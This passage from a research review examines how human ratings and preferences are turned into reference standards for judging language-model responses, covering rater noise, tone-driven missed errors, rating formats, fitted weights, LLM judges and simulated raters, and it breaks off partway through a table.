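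The researchers argue that the errors would not all average out over many ratings, because averaging cannot remove systematic effects. The reactor prompts may be an example of such an effect. The researchers accept that statistical models can already estimate how noisy each rater and item is, but argue that a single noise model would blur the difference between a rating that contains no information and one that is informative only under a particular wording. They also cite the bias towards leniency, which is weaker support because it depends on the inconsistency ratio.

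They also answer the objection that retesting costs too much, saying that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 rating budget. They say safety training and evaluation still rely on people's judgements, in response to the suggestion that human feedback will matter less as developers train models on tasks with checkable answers. They concede that nobody yet knows how common these problems are in other datasets or how much they affect trained models.

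The PRISM scores in this analysis are overall ratings, and the PluriHarms scores measure the harmfulness of prompts, so applying the results to ratings of a response's correctness or coherence is an inference. Dimension ratings could be more stable, because a rater who scores accuracy and tone separately does not have to decide each time which matters more. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend separate ratings for this reason, but they did not test whether these are more stable. Separate ratings could also create new non-attitudes, since few people have a considered view on, for example, the complexity of a greeting.

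### Confident wording and missed errors

Raters can also be consistently wrong. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a response's tone affects how many errors people notice. They gave language models hidden instructions to respond either authoritatively or cautiously, and either in technical language or in words suitable for a child. One group of crowdworkers marked errors, another gave overall ratings from 1 to 5, and a third confirmed that the instructions had changed the tone.

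Because the instructions might also change the real number of errors, the researchers checked a subset of 300 responses themselves. These are the shares marked as containing a factual error, leaving out refusals:

| Hidden instruction | Marked by crowdworkers | Marked by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
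| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

By the crowdworkers' marks, assertive responses were the most accurate and cautious ones the least, but the researchers found the opposite. The two groups also disagreed about how often responses misrepresented the request. Crowdworkers marked this error in 2.6% of assertive responses and 8.5% of cautious ones, while the researchers marked it in 19.3% and 14.6%. Language complexity had no significant effect on the crowdworkers' marks for factual errors.

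If correctness scores have the same bias, an aggregation method that rewards confidence could match the reference standard better than one that rewards accuracy. The researchers' own error rates are rough, since 300 responses across five settings is about 60 per setting, and the researchers knew what they were testing. The cautious responses also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. These points make the true error rates uncertain, but they do not explain why crowdworkers missed so many more errors when the tone was assertive.

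In another test, Hosking and colleagues deliberately produced something like a halo effect by showing raters some responses that the same model had written for a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but their facts were no less true, and the researchers had told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters still marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched responses. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between dimensions, because the researchers controlled which responses were irrelevant.

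They also used a separate set of 900 responses to examine which errors lower people's overall ratings. In a regression, refusing a reasonable request had the greatest weight, while factual errors and misrepresenting the request had much less. Four of the ten error types had no measurable effect, but each occurred in less than 1% of responses. The low weight for factual errors may partly reflect noisy marks, which shrink regression weights. Raters agreed least about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) and most about refusals (0.94).

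Marking errors first also changed the overall ratings, making them more closely related to the errors than the ratings from people who gave only an overall rating. HelpSteer's raters scored helpfulness alongside the other four dimensions, so those dimensions may explain more of the variation in helpfulness than they would if different people had scored helpfulness alone.

### Scoring a response or choosing between two

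The format of the question can also change which option people prefer. In a 1971 experiment, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, looked for similar conflicts in judgements of language models' responses, but used different people for scoring and comparing. Thirteen crowdworkers scored responses one at a time from 1 to 7, and thirteen others compared the same responses in 500 pairs, with ties allowed. The researchers combined three people's judgements in each format and checked whether the scores and comparisons agreed.

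The two formats conflicted for 59.4% of the pairs. In 45.0% of all pairs, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

Some of this is ordinary disagreement between raters. Within the comparison format, a fourth person agreed with the combined verdict of three others 62.7% of the time, counting half a point when only one side called a tie. Under the same scoring, the combined verdicts from the two formats agreed 63.1% of the time. The format may still have had some effect, because two combined verdicts should agree more often than one person agrees with a combined verdict.

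Bansal and colleagues also collected scores with both responses shown together. These conflicted with the scores for responses shown one at a time in 58% of 500 pairs, though both used the same 1–7 scale. Most of the conflict therefore doesn't seem to come from the difference between scoring and choosing. It could come from seeing the responses side by side or, again, from ordinary rating errors.

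The format also affected which training method looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's scores and another on its comparisons. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses to each of 553 new prompts, and people judged the picks against responses from an older OpenAI model, DaVinci-003.

When people compared responses directly, those picked by the comparison-trained model won 45.1% of the time, against 39.2% for the score-trained model and 33.9% for responses picked at random. When people scored the responses instead, the comparison-trained model improved on random picks by 4.3 points and the score-trained model by 5. Bansal and colleagues conclude that each evaluation format favours the method trained on the same format. The 0.7-point gap is too small to show that the order reverses, but the comparison-trained model's lead of nearly 6 points disappeared.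 A researcher who used only the scores as the reference standard would have found no advantage in training on comparisons.

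## Comparison with people's overall choices

Researchers can avoid choosing weights for the dimensions by asking people which response they prefer overall and using those choices as the ground truth, since each person weighs the dimensions when choosing. Researchers can also use overall choices to test a composite score, because a good summary of what people want should predict choices that weren't used to build it.

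### Fitting weights and testing them

The usual test starts with people who judge two responses on each dimension and also choose one overall. The researcher fits the weights β that make these choices as probable as possible:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σₖ βₖ · dₖ))

where dₖ is A's score on dimension k minus B's. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of the dimension ratings as the hidden score. If people gave overall ratings instead of choosing, linear regression does the same job. The researcher then uses the fitted weights to predict choices by new raters on new prompts. New prompts guard against weights that suit only a few subjects, and new raters guard against weights that suit only a few people.

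No weighting of the dimension ratings can predict a rater's occasional mistakes, so the result should be compared with a benchmark, such as how often a second person makes the same overall choice. The individual weights are also hard to estimate if there is a halo effect, where a rater's general impression influences the ratings on separate dimensions.

Weights that pass this test describe how people choose, but people can choose badly. Suppose experts have marked the factual errors in a set of responses, and only 30% of raters notice any given error. Those who notice always choose the correct response, and the others choose at random if the responses are otherwise alike, so the correct response wins 65% of the time (β = 0.62). Everyone notices formatting, and the better-formatted of two correct responses wins 80% of the time (β = 1.39). A composite with these weights ranks a well-formatted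 wrong answer above a plain correct one. New raters will agree with that ranking 56% of the time, although all of them would have rejected the wrong answer if they had noticed the error.

### Predicting a person's choice from their own ratings and from other people's

An early test on language models' responses came in October 2024, when *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) released overall choices by HelpSteer2's raters. After scoring both responses on the five dimensions, each rater said which was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. Raters could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. The team averaged the three most similar answers for each pair, as it had with the scores.

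The averaged preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference between the two helpfulness scores. But when two responses had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a five-point scale seems too coarse to record small differences.

The 0.90 is a generous estimate of how well dimension ratings predict choices, because helpfulness is itself an overall rating and the same people gave the scores and then the preferences. Filtering probably raised the figure too, since it increased the raters' agreement about preferences from a kappa of 0.489 to 0.843.

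Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on both kinds of data and tested them on RewardBench. A model trained only on the helpfulness scores got 93.0%, one trained on all five dimensions got 92.4%, and the best model trained only on the choices got 92.7%. These differences are too small to show that any of the three is better. Training the helpfulness model further on the choices raised its result to 93.7%, which suggests that the choices contain some information that the scores lack.

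Some of RewardBench's labels come from GPT-4 rather than people, and this affected the ranking. The team's final model was within 2.2 points of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B on three difficult subsets with human labels, but 11 to 19 points behind it on three subsets with GPT-4's labels. The Skywork model's training data included pairs that GPT-4 had judged.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how much it matters that the same person supplies both the ratings and the overall choice. It used MultiPref, in which four raters judge each pair of responses on three dimensions and also make an overall choice. The paper compared 2,707 overall choices by 80 raters with the results of a cautious rule, which picks a winner only if one response is better on at least one dimension and worse on none.

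The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 0.6% of cases when it used that rater's own dimension judgements, and in 28.8% when it used the average of the other three raters' dimension judgements. The gap was about as large with one other rater instead of three, so averaging did not cause it.

The first figure means that people almost never contradict themselves on a single form, which could partly reflect a halo effect or a wish to look consistent. The second is more relevant to a reference standard, because a composite of some raters' scores has to predict what other people want. However, part of the 28.8% arises because people also disagree about which response is better overall. To isolate the effect of using dimensions, one would need to know how often the other raters' *overall* choices differ from the same rater's choice.

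### When the dimensions conflict

Weights matter only when one response is better on some dimensions and worse on others. Pan and colleagues tested fitted weights on such conflicts. For each rater, they took up to four conflicting pairs from the earlier part of the data and kept every set of weights consistent with the rater's choices. For example, if one response is more helpful, the other is more truthful by the same amount, and the rater chooses the more helpful one, they can rule out any weights that favour truthfulness over helpfulness. On later pairs, the method named a winner only if every remaining set of weights gave the same result.

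This settled 110 more pairs. The rater had an overall preference in 106 of them, and the method got 16 of those wrong (15.1%), compared with 0.7% for the pairs without a conflict. That is much better than guessing but leaves many choices unexplained. Using up to eight earlier pairs per rater did not help, as the method still got 16 of 95 wrong. No weights could fit the choices of two raters when the researchers used up to four pairs, or of four raters when they used up to eight.

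Conflicts may also be too rare to reveal much about the weights. Pan and colleagues examined 30,425 comparisons from another dataset, HUMAINE, in which people judge task performance, communication style, interaction, and trust and safety, then name an overall winner. Counting which side won more dimensions produced a winner in 88% of comparisons. When the person also had an overall preference, the count matched it 98.1% of the time.

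Only 756 comparisons had one side rated better on three dimensions and the other side rated better on the fourth. People with an overall preference chose the side that was better on three dimensions in 695 of 723 cases. They chose the other side more often when it was better on trust and safety (14 of 225 cases) than when it was better on one of the other dimensions (14 of 498). This hints that people give safety extra weight, but it is based on only 28 choices. Almost any sensible weights would predict overall choices well on the full dataset, so high accuracy there is weak evidence for any particular set of weights.

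### How much people's choices depend on errors

In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed ordinary users' choices on Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two language models and pick the better answer. They compared 5,240 pairs of responses on 29 properties. GPT-4-Turbo, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, rated properties such as friendliness and clarity and listed errors by severity, while the researchers measured length by counting words.

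A logistic regression then estimated how often a response would win if it was better on one property and equal on all the others. These are the estimates for having fewer errors, averaged over different kinds of request:

| Severity of the errors | People | GPT-4-Turbo | Highest among 31 other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 49.0% | 50.1% | 50.5% |
| Moderate | 52.5% | 58.0% | 55.7% |
| Severe | 62.9% | 76.2% | 65.3% |

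Li and colleagues conclude that people are less sensitive to errors than advanced models such as GPT-4-Turbo. They also find that people dislike responses in which a model admits its limits and prefer responses that support their own views.

Users may have missed many of the errors, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment did when responses sounded confident, so the table does not show how much people mind errors they know about. GPT-4-Turbo also had an advantage over people in this comparison because it both labelled the errors and chose between the responses. The other models did not have this advantage, and even their highest figure for severe errors was close to the human one. Four of the researchers checked the error labels and agreed with 85.1% of them.

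The weights also varied with the type of request. In casual conversation, for instance, length improved a response's chances of being chosen more than any other property. A single set of weights for all prompts would hide such differences.

### Learning each rater's weights

People may also weight the qualities differently. In *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025), 24 trained annotators rated conversations with IT-support chatbots. They answered eight questions about qualities such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and scored their overall satisfaction from 1 to 4. GPT-3.5 answered the same nine questions. A small neural network then learned to predict each annotator's satisfaction from GPT-3.5's answers, using some weights shared by all annotators and others specific to each one.

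The researchers tested the network on synthetic conversations that it had not seen in training, and then on 223 real ones. Thirteen of the same annotators held and rated the real conversations, so this was a test on new conversations but not on new people. To find out how much better the predictions could be, the researchers also gave the network the annotators' own answers to the eight questions. These are the correlations with the annotators' satisfaction scores:

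| Answers given to the network | Weights | Synthetic conversations | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's overall score only | personal | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5's nine answers | personal | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| GPT-3.5's answers and the annotator's own eight | personal | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3.5's answers and the annotator's own eight | same for everyone | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| GPT-3.5's answers and other annotators' eight | same for everyone | 0.36 | not available |

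As in MultiPref, other people's dimension ratings predict a person's overall verdict less well than their own do (a correlation of 0.36 against 0.48). Personal weights raise the correlation from 0.48 to 0.61 on the synthetic conversations, but part of this gain arises because some annotators give higher scores than others, not because their priorities differ. Correcting for how each annotator used the 1–4 scale, without personal weights, produced a third of the gain on the synthetic conversations and half of it on the real ones.

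Even an annotator's own answers and personal weights leave about half of the variation in satisfaction unexplained (a correlation of 0.72). The eight questions may not have covered something the annotators cared about, or their satisfaction scores may have been noisy.

The errors that Hashemi and colleagues report are hard to reconcile with these correlations. Always guessing the average score gives a root mean squared error of 0.82 points on the synthetic conversations. Predictions with a correlation of 0.40 could reduce this to about 0.75 at best, but the reported error is 0.40. The correlations give a more cautious estimate of how well the method works.

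### Sound verdicts with different weights

A judge can be right about every dimension and still make a different overall choice from people, because it may give some dimensions more weight than they do. Li, Cvejić and colleagues (2026) make this point about LLM judges of computer code in *CriterAlign*. It applies even if the judge's verdict on each dimension stays the same when the two programs swap places.

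Their system writes dimensions for each task and compares the two programs on each one. It looks more closely at ties and discards verdicts that change when the programs swap places. A language model then makes the overall choice. The researchers avoid a fixed weighted sum because the right trade-off depends on the task. A serious bug may outweigh several small advantages in style, while appearance may decide between two web pages. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, also cites evidence that fixed criteria approximate complex reward functions poorly.

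To bring the system's priorities closer to people's, the researchers ran an ordinary LLM judge on a fifth of the data and compared its choices with human ones. A language model then wrote guidance on what the judge had missed or overrated compared with people. The full system matched 66.3% of the held-out human choices, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary judge. This gain cannot be attributed to better weighting alone, because the system also changed how the judge compared programs. The guidance also relies on a language model's guesses about why people voted as they did.

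LLM judges often leave their trade-offs unstated. Pan and colleagues showed GPT-6.1-sol, a recent OpenAI model, 200 pairs of responses with conflicting dimensions, each in both orders, without telling it how to weigh the dimensions. It picked a winner in 176 of the 400 cases, and in 153 of those it had judged every dimension correctly. But in 119 of the 176, its output gave no indication of the trade-off behind its choice.

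### Order from comparisons, scale from ratings

Choices show which of two responses is better, but not whether either is good. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, combined choices with ratings to get an order and a scale. They used 150 Chinese paintings in three categories. Five experts per category scored every painting in it from 1 to 5 on brush technique, coloration, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. The experts also compared 612 pairs of paintings on each criterion.

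The experts agreed more closely when they compared paintings than when they rated them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all the experts produce the same ranking, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each painting appeared in about 24 comparisons on each dimension but got one rating from each expert, which would give comparisons an advantage. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons still did better with equal numbers of judgements.

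They then combined the two formats as follows:

1. They chose anchor paintings at different levels of the scale, on which the experts' ratings nearly agreed.
2. They estimated the quality of every painting from the comparisons, while pulling the anchors towards their mean ratings.
3. They converted the estimates to the 1–5 scale with an S-shaped curve fitted to the anchors.

For the second step, they tried two statistical methods, each with and without the pull towards the anchors, giving four constructions. The first method was Elo, a rating system from chess that adjusts both items' scores after every comparison. The second was the Davidson model, which extends Bradley–Terry to allow ties.

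| Construction | Average difference between Elo and Davidson scores | Groups where the two sets of scores had similar distributions |
|---|---|---|
| With anchors | 0.157 points | 15 of 15 |
| Without anchors | 0.282 points | 8 of 15 |

Each group is one category of painting on one dimension. When anchors fix the scale, Elo and Davidson put 98.5% of pairs in the same order, so the choice between them matters little. However, this agreement does not show that the scores are accurate, because both methods use the same comparisons and the anchors pull both towards the same targets.

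Combining the formats also does not determine how much weight to give brush technique relative to composition, since it produces a separate score for each. A researcher could estimate the weights from the experts' judgements of overall quality, but they would again describe the experts' choices without justifying those choices.

### Choosing a judge or voting rule by human rankings

Some researchers use human rankings to select a judge or rule, which they then apply to new data. Gan, Mooney and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards*, needed to score short reports that language models had written about charts. They designed three LLM judges, with easy, moderate and harsh instructions, and each judge averaged its scores on several dimensions. For each judge, they selected five reports, ranging from its lowest-scoring to its highest-scoring. Four experts then compared these reports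 in pairs.

The harsh judge's rankings were the closest to the experts' on both datasets. Its Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, was 0.55 on one dataset and 0.65 on the other.

Gan and colleagues also used Kendall's W to measure how much the experts agreed with each other. It ranged from 0.51 to 0.65 across the six sets of reports, while four people ranking at random would average 0.25. The harsh judge's reports on the first dataset had a W of 0.59, which corresponds to an average rank correlation of about 0.45 between two experts. The experts agreed a fair amount but were far from unanimous.

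Without this check, a researcher could pick a judge because it happened to match a consensus that was mostly noise. The check also helps explain a poor match. If the experts agree closely, the judge is probably at fault, but if they don't, no judge could match them all.

The test was small, and agreement among the experts does not make up for that. Each judge was tested on its own set of five reports, which gives only ten pairs. On the first dataset, the harsh judge's tau varied between experts with a standard deviation of 0.30, larger than its lead of 0.10 over the moderate judge. Gan and colleagues also ran the judge on GPT-4.1-nano in the main experiments, but used GPT-4o when comparing it with the experts.

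In *LLMs Judge Themselves*, the Kemeny–Young rule came closest to the human ranking, but its lead was also narrow. On a set of general questions, its average correlation with that ranking was 0.367, against 0.345 for the next best rule. By Kendall's tau, Dodgson's rule, which favours the options closest to winning every head-to-head vote, was slightly ahead of Kemeny–Young (0.370 against 0.362). Each rule's results varied far more than these gaps from one question to the next, with standard deviations between 0.34 and 0.54, so it is unclear which rule matches the human ranking best.

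The study uses Chatbot Arena's overall ranking of six models as the human reference for every question. A voting rule therefore loses credit if it correctly finds that a usually weaker model gave the best answer to a question. Nobody asked people to rank the six answers to each question, so there is no way to check whether they would have agreed. With several human rankings per question, the researchers could have separated the questions where people agreed from those where no rule could match everyone.

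Another option is to remove cases where people disagree. *Fine-grained Image Aesthetic Assessment* (2026) had ten annotators compare each pair in a series of similar images, and dropped images that the annotators could not tell apart. This makes the standard more reliable but removes the close cases, where a better method could improve most on the others.

Agreement among LLM judges is a cheaper check, but it cannot replace agreement among people. *CalibratedRubric* (2026) kept only the criteria on which several LLM judges agreed, which raised the judges' agreement with human labels from 0.604 to 0.743 on one benchmark. But the judges gave positive labels 55.6% to 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.1% for people.

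## Simulation: raters whose preferences are known

When an aggregation method disagrees with human judgements, either the method or the raters could be wrong. In a simulation, the experimenter decides what each rater prefers, generates ratings or choices from those preferences, and checks which aggregation method recovers the preferences. A simulated rater is the formula or prompted language model that turns the preferences into ratings or choices.

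Simulation also lets researchers change one feature of the data at a time. *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) uses simulated data because the few real datasets cannot show how the number of items, the number of annotators and the spread in annotators' reliability each affect a method.

If a method recovers the preferences of simulated raters who weight the dimensions consistently and make independent errors, it should also work for people who behave that way. But the simulation cannot show that people behave that way, however many raters it includes. Failures are more informative, because a method that fails when its own assumptions hold is unlikely to do better with real people.

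### Random weights on existing ratings

One design takes the dimension ratings from a real dataset and invents only the raters' priorities. Rater j gets random weights wⱼₖ and values response i at

uᵢⱼ = Σₖ wⱼₖ · mᵢₖ

where mᵢₖ is the response's rating on dimension k. The rater chooses the response with the higher value, or, if the experimenter wants some mistakes, chooses it with the Bradley–Terry probability.

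*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) uses random weights on 13 features of UltraFeedback responses to test reward models that adapt to each user. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) draws weights on six moral dimensions, including care and loyalty, from a population with two clusters of opinion. It estimates each simulated annotator's weights from 20 comparisons the annotator makes, then has the annotators vote according to those estimates under four voting rules, including the Borda count and the Copeland rule. This is more realistic than using the true weights, which a developer would never know. However, the ratings on the six dimensions are unusually consistent, as the two raters who supplied them gave the same score 93.4% of the time and never differed by more than one point.

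The experimenter must also decide how much the raters differ. *PREF-XAI* (2026), a study of how to explain a model's decisions to different users, draws each weight uniformly between 0 and 1 and rescales the weights to sum to 1. No user can then dislike a quality that another user likes, although the paper describes the result as a broad spectrum of preferences. With many uncorrelated dimensions of equal spread, two such users' scores would correlate at about 0.75 on average, and the users would agree on roughly three quarters of pairs. If the weights came from a normal distribution centred on zero, the average correlation would be zero. Barreto and colleagues found that their adaptive model gains more when raters' preferences vary more, so the choice of distribution affects how much better such a model looks.

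In both studies, the method assumes the same kind of preferences that the experimenters gave the raters. PREF-XAI's simulated users have a utility function of the same form as the model used to recover it, and Barreto and colleagues' reward model assumes a weighted sum of features. The experiments therefore test whether a method can find the right weights from a limited number of choices. They cannot include a user who values detail only when the answer is correct, because no fixed weights produce that preference. They also treat the dimension ratings as accurate, so any halo effect in the ratings becomes part of the simulated raters' "true" preferences.

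Generating more choices from the same simulated raters does not make those raters more representative of the population. An experimenter could easily generate a million choices from ten simulated raters, but they would reflect only ten sets of weights. Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on the gap between a reward model's average error on the collected data and its error for the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, this limit stays above zero even with unlimited comparisons from each. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the limit is lowest when each comparison comes from a different rater.

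### Language models that play different people

The other common design describes each rater in words and asks a language model to judge responses in character. For example, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play three types of annotator who compare short descriptions of Paris:

| Focus of the description | Type 1 (40% of annotators) | Type 2 (30%) | Type 3 (30%) |
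|---|---|---|---|
| Romance | really like | mildly interested | very uninterested |
| Art | mildly interested | very uninterested | really like |
| Food | very uninterested | really like | mildly interested |

If the model follows these instructions, romance beats art by 70% to 30%, art beats food by 70% to 30%, and food beats romance by 60% to 40%. These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking agrees with all three. The Borda count ranks romance first, with an average win rate of 55%, followed by art with 50% and food with 45%. The experimenter can calculate all this before collecting any choices, whereas with real annotators a cycle could result from rating errors.

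However, when a language model simulates the rater, the experimenter controls only the instructions. Unlike a formula, which always applies its weights, the model may play a character inconsistently, or its own tendencies may affect the choice.

### Ten judges and fourteen personas

In the study by Sprejer and colleagues, the raters were fourteen personas played by a language model, and the aggregators had to predict a random persona's score from those of the ten LLM judges. The researchers trained the aggregators on 80% of the 2,000 UltraFeedback samples and tested them on the rest:

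| Way of predicting the persona's score | R squared |
|---|---|
| Small neural network | 0.578 |
| Sum of smooth curves, one per judge | 0.575 |
| Linear baselines | 0.544 |
| Mean of the ten judges, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.498 |
| Best single judge, rescaled to 0–10 | 0.353 |

The linear baselines fit a regression line to either the mean of the judges or the best single judge. If the 0.544 is for the line fitted to the mean, more than half of the neural network's lead over the plain mean (0.578 against 0.498) comes from adjusting the scale. That adjustment doesn't change the order of the answers, so a developer who only wants to rank them would gain less from the network than its lead suggests.

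The aggregator with one curve per judge had an R squared of 0.625 when the reference standard was GPT-4's ratings from UltraFeedback, 0.575 when it was a random persona's ratings, and 0.695 when it was the average of all fourteen personas' ratings.

The rise from 0.575 to 0.695 does not require better predictions. The aggregator sees only the judges' scores, so it cannot know which persona scored an answer or how that persona differs from the average. If s is the average persona score's share of the variance in the random persona's scores, the same predictions satisfy

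R²(random persona) = s × R²(average persona)

The reported figures give s = 0.575 / 0.695, or about 0.83, so even an aggregator that predicted the average persona perfectly would reach only about 0.83 when a random persona supplied the score. The estimate is approximate because the researchers retrained the aggregator for each reference.

Since s is the same for every aggregator, averaging the personas should not change which aggregator performs best. The neural network did fall behind the curves (0.690 against 0.695), but with 400 test samples, such a small gap is weak evidence of a real difference. Switching to GPT-4's ratings or to a single persona is a bigger change, because it replaces the preferences the methods have to match.

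Training separately on each persona gave R squared values from 0.442 for the child to 0.693 for the student. Sprejer and colleagues think the values differ because some personas score more consistently than others. Alternatively, the ten judges may not measure what the child persona responds to. Having each persona score the same answers twice would help separate these explanations.

No human rated anything in these tests. But the researchers describe R squared as the share of variance in human preferences that a model explains, and say their analysis of the judges' importance reveals what humans value most. In that analysis, truthfulness and instruction-following were among the most important judges, while harmlessness and explanatory depth contributed little. The researchers find the harmlessness result concerning, but they measured importance by statistical significance, and a harmlessness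 score could have little influence because few answers were harmful.

The paper is more careful in its limitations section, which acknowledges that the targets are not human annotations and that using language models as both the judges and the reference is circular. It recommends using a small set of human ratings to check the scale and the rankings.

Sprejer and colleagues also simulated flawed raters by corrupting some of the training scores. R squared stayed above 0.50 when 30% of the scores had random errors. It fell below 0.40 when half of the scores came from personas that were consistently too harsh or too generous, or that compressed their scores into a range of 2 to 8. Random errors partly cancel out in training, but the other two distortions lead the aggregator to learn the wrong scale.

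In another test, the researchers distorted the judges' scores, for example by making judges too generous. The plain mean lost up to 40% of its R squared, but the trained aggregators' R squared barely changed. The researchers explain that training lets an aggregator learn each judge's scale. If so, the result is close to guaranteed, because the distortions don't change the order of each judge's scores, so a flexible curve can undo the distortions. Judges who all made the same factual mistake would be a harder test.

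### Simulations of preference averaging

Aouad and colleagues tested their sign estimator on 200 digital twins, drawn from a set that other researchers had built from real people's answers to about 500 survey questions. GPT-4o-mini read a summary of each person's answers and estimated the probability that the person would prefer one chatbot response to the other, for 43,834 pairs of responses. Aouad and colleagues then fitted a utility function to each twin's probabilities, as a weighted sum of 2,880 features from another language model. They treated these functions as the twins' true preferences and generated new choices from them.

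This design has a stronger link to real people than invented personas do. Language models given part of a person's survey answers predicted the rest with about 88% accuracy, but that result may not carry over to judging chatbot responses, which is a different task.

The simulation also assumes that the language model's confidence measures how much people care and can be compared between people. If GPT-4o-mini gives one twin a 90% chance of preferring a response and another twin a 60% chance, the Bradley–Terry model turns these into utility differences of 2.2 and 0.4, so the first twin has more than five times as much influence on the average for that pair. Nobody has checked the language model's confidence against how much the real people care.

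Aouad and colleagues measured how often each method ordered a pair differently from the twins' average utility, then repeated the test with larger differences between the twins:

| Variance of the twins' preferences | Standard reward model | Sign estimator |
|---|---|---|
| As fitted | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| 4 times as large | 12.6% | 8.9% |
| 8 times as large | 15.4% | 10.0% |
| 12 times as large | 18.2% | 11.2% |

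The researchers did not impose on the twins the symmetry that the sign estimator's guarantee requires, so the simulation shows that the estimator can still help without it. They also compared it with a method that sorts users into groups and fits a reward model to each. Using two groups improved on the standard model, but using three or five did worse than using two, and the sign estimator beat them all without tracking who made each choice. All these comparisons use average utility as the reference, which favours a method designed to recover it.

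*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller simulation that relies more heavily on its assumptions. It uses 60 programmed raters in three groups of 20. One group prefers concise responses of 20–35 words, another detailed responses of 60–90 words, and the third technical or formal responses of 40–60 words. The raters made 971 comparisons. A single reward model trained on all the groups' choices predicted 46.9% of the test choices, while separate reward models for three automatically detected clusters of preferences predicted 67.9%.

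A single model should do badly here, because the groups want different lengths and the model has no information about who is choosing. With about 240 test comparisons, its score of 46.9% is indistinguishable from guessing. The clustering method uses the length of the responses that each rater preferred, which is one of the main features that the experimenters used to define the groups. Real disagreements may not follow a feature that is so easy to identify. The method also has to match each new rater with one of the three reward models, and the paper does not explain how. If the match uses the rater's choices in the test, the method has an unfair advantage.

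Gopinadh and colleagues' experiment does not support their conclusion that averaging lets a majority dominate minorities even without noise. The three groups are the same size, so there is no majority, and the raters follow their group's taste only 80% to 85% of the time, so the data is noisy. They also report that separate models narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 points, but with only about 80 test comparisons per group, a change of this size could easily be chance. The experiment does show that one reward model cannot satisfy groups with opposing tastes, though this follows from the design.

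### Checking simulated raters against people

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of whether simulated raters rank methods as people do. They trained models on simulated choices and evaluated them with simulated raters, then did the same with human choices and human raters. The simulated raters were 13 combinations of prompts and OpenAI models, and they flipped a quarter of the simulated choices used for training. A thousand simulated choices cost $6, compared with about $300 for a thousand human ones.

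Across eleven systems, the simulated and human rankings correlated at 0.98. Some of those systems were existing models, such as GPT-4, whose training did not depend on either kind of choice. Excluding these models, the correlation was 0.94.

The rankings disagreed in two places. People slightly preferred a model trained on 10,000 example responses to one trained on 52,000, while the simulated raters preferred the latter. People also put ChatGPT just below the study's best reinforcement-learning model, with win rates of 52.9% and 55.1% against an older OpenAI model. The simulated raters put ChatGPT far ahead, by 61.4% to 46.8%. GPT-4's win rate was also about nine points higher with simulated raters than with people. The simulated raters ran on OpenAI models, so they may have favoured the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

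Dubois and colleagues also found that a simulated rater can agree with people on individual choices and still give misleading results about methods. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with the majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%), but its choices were much more consistent than people's. With human choices, training a model too hard to satisfy the reward model eventually made its responses worse, because the model exploited the reward model's mistakes. With the single GPT-4 rater, this decline did not appear, and picking the best of 1,024 responses looked much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the human results. The decline reappeared when the researchers used all 13 simulated raters and flipped some choices at random, so the simulation had to include realistic errors in addition to matching people's preferences.

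In a more demanding comparison, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026, *PRISM-X*) invited 530 participants from the PRISM study back after two years to talk with four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers had trained a second version on the pooled preferences of PRISM participants and a third to adapt to each participant's earlier ratings. The fourth chatbot received a description of the participant in its prompt.

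GPT-4o then played each participant, using their demographic details and what they had written about their values and how a chatbot should behave. It ranked the chatbots after reading the participant's real conversations in one condition, and after holding its own in the other.

Overall, people ranked the individually trained chatbot first, followed by the one trained on pooled preferences, the standard model and the prompted one. GPT-4o produced the same order when it held its own conversations, but swapped the top two when it read the human conversations. The strength scores estimated from the simulated and human rankings still correlated at 0.98 or 0.99, but with only four chatbots, a correlation can be that high even if the order is wrong.

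The swap affects the comparison most relevant to aggregation, between pooling everyone's preferences and adapting to each person. This was also the closest comparison for participants. Their rankings showed no statistically significant difference between the top two, whose ratings differed by only 1.46 points out of 100. Simulated raters recovered the larger differences but were unreliable for this smaller one.

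They were much worse at predicting individual rankings:

| Measure | Participants | GPT-4o, reading the real conversations | GPT-4o, holding its own | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
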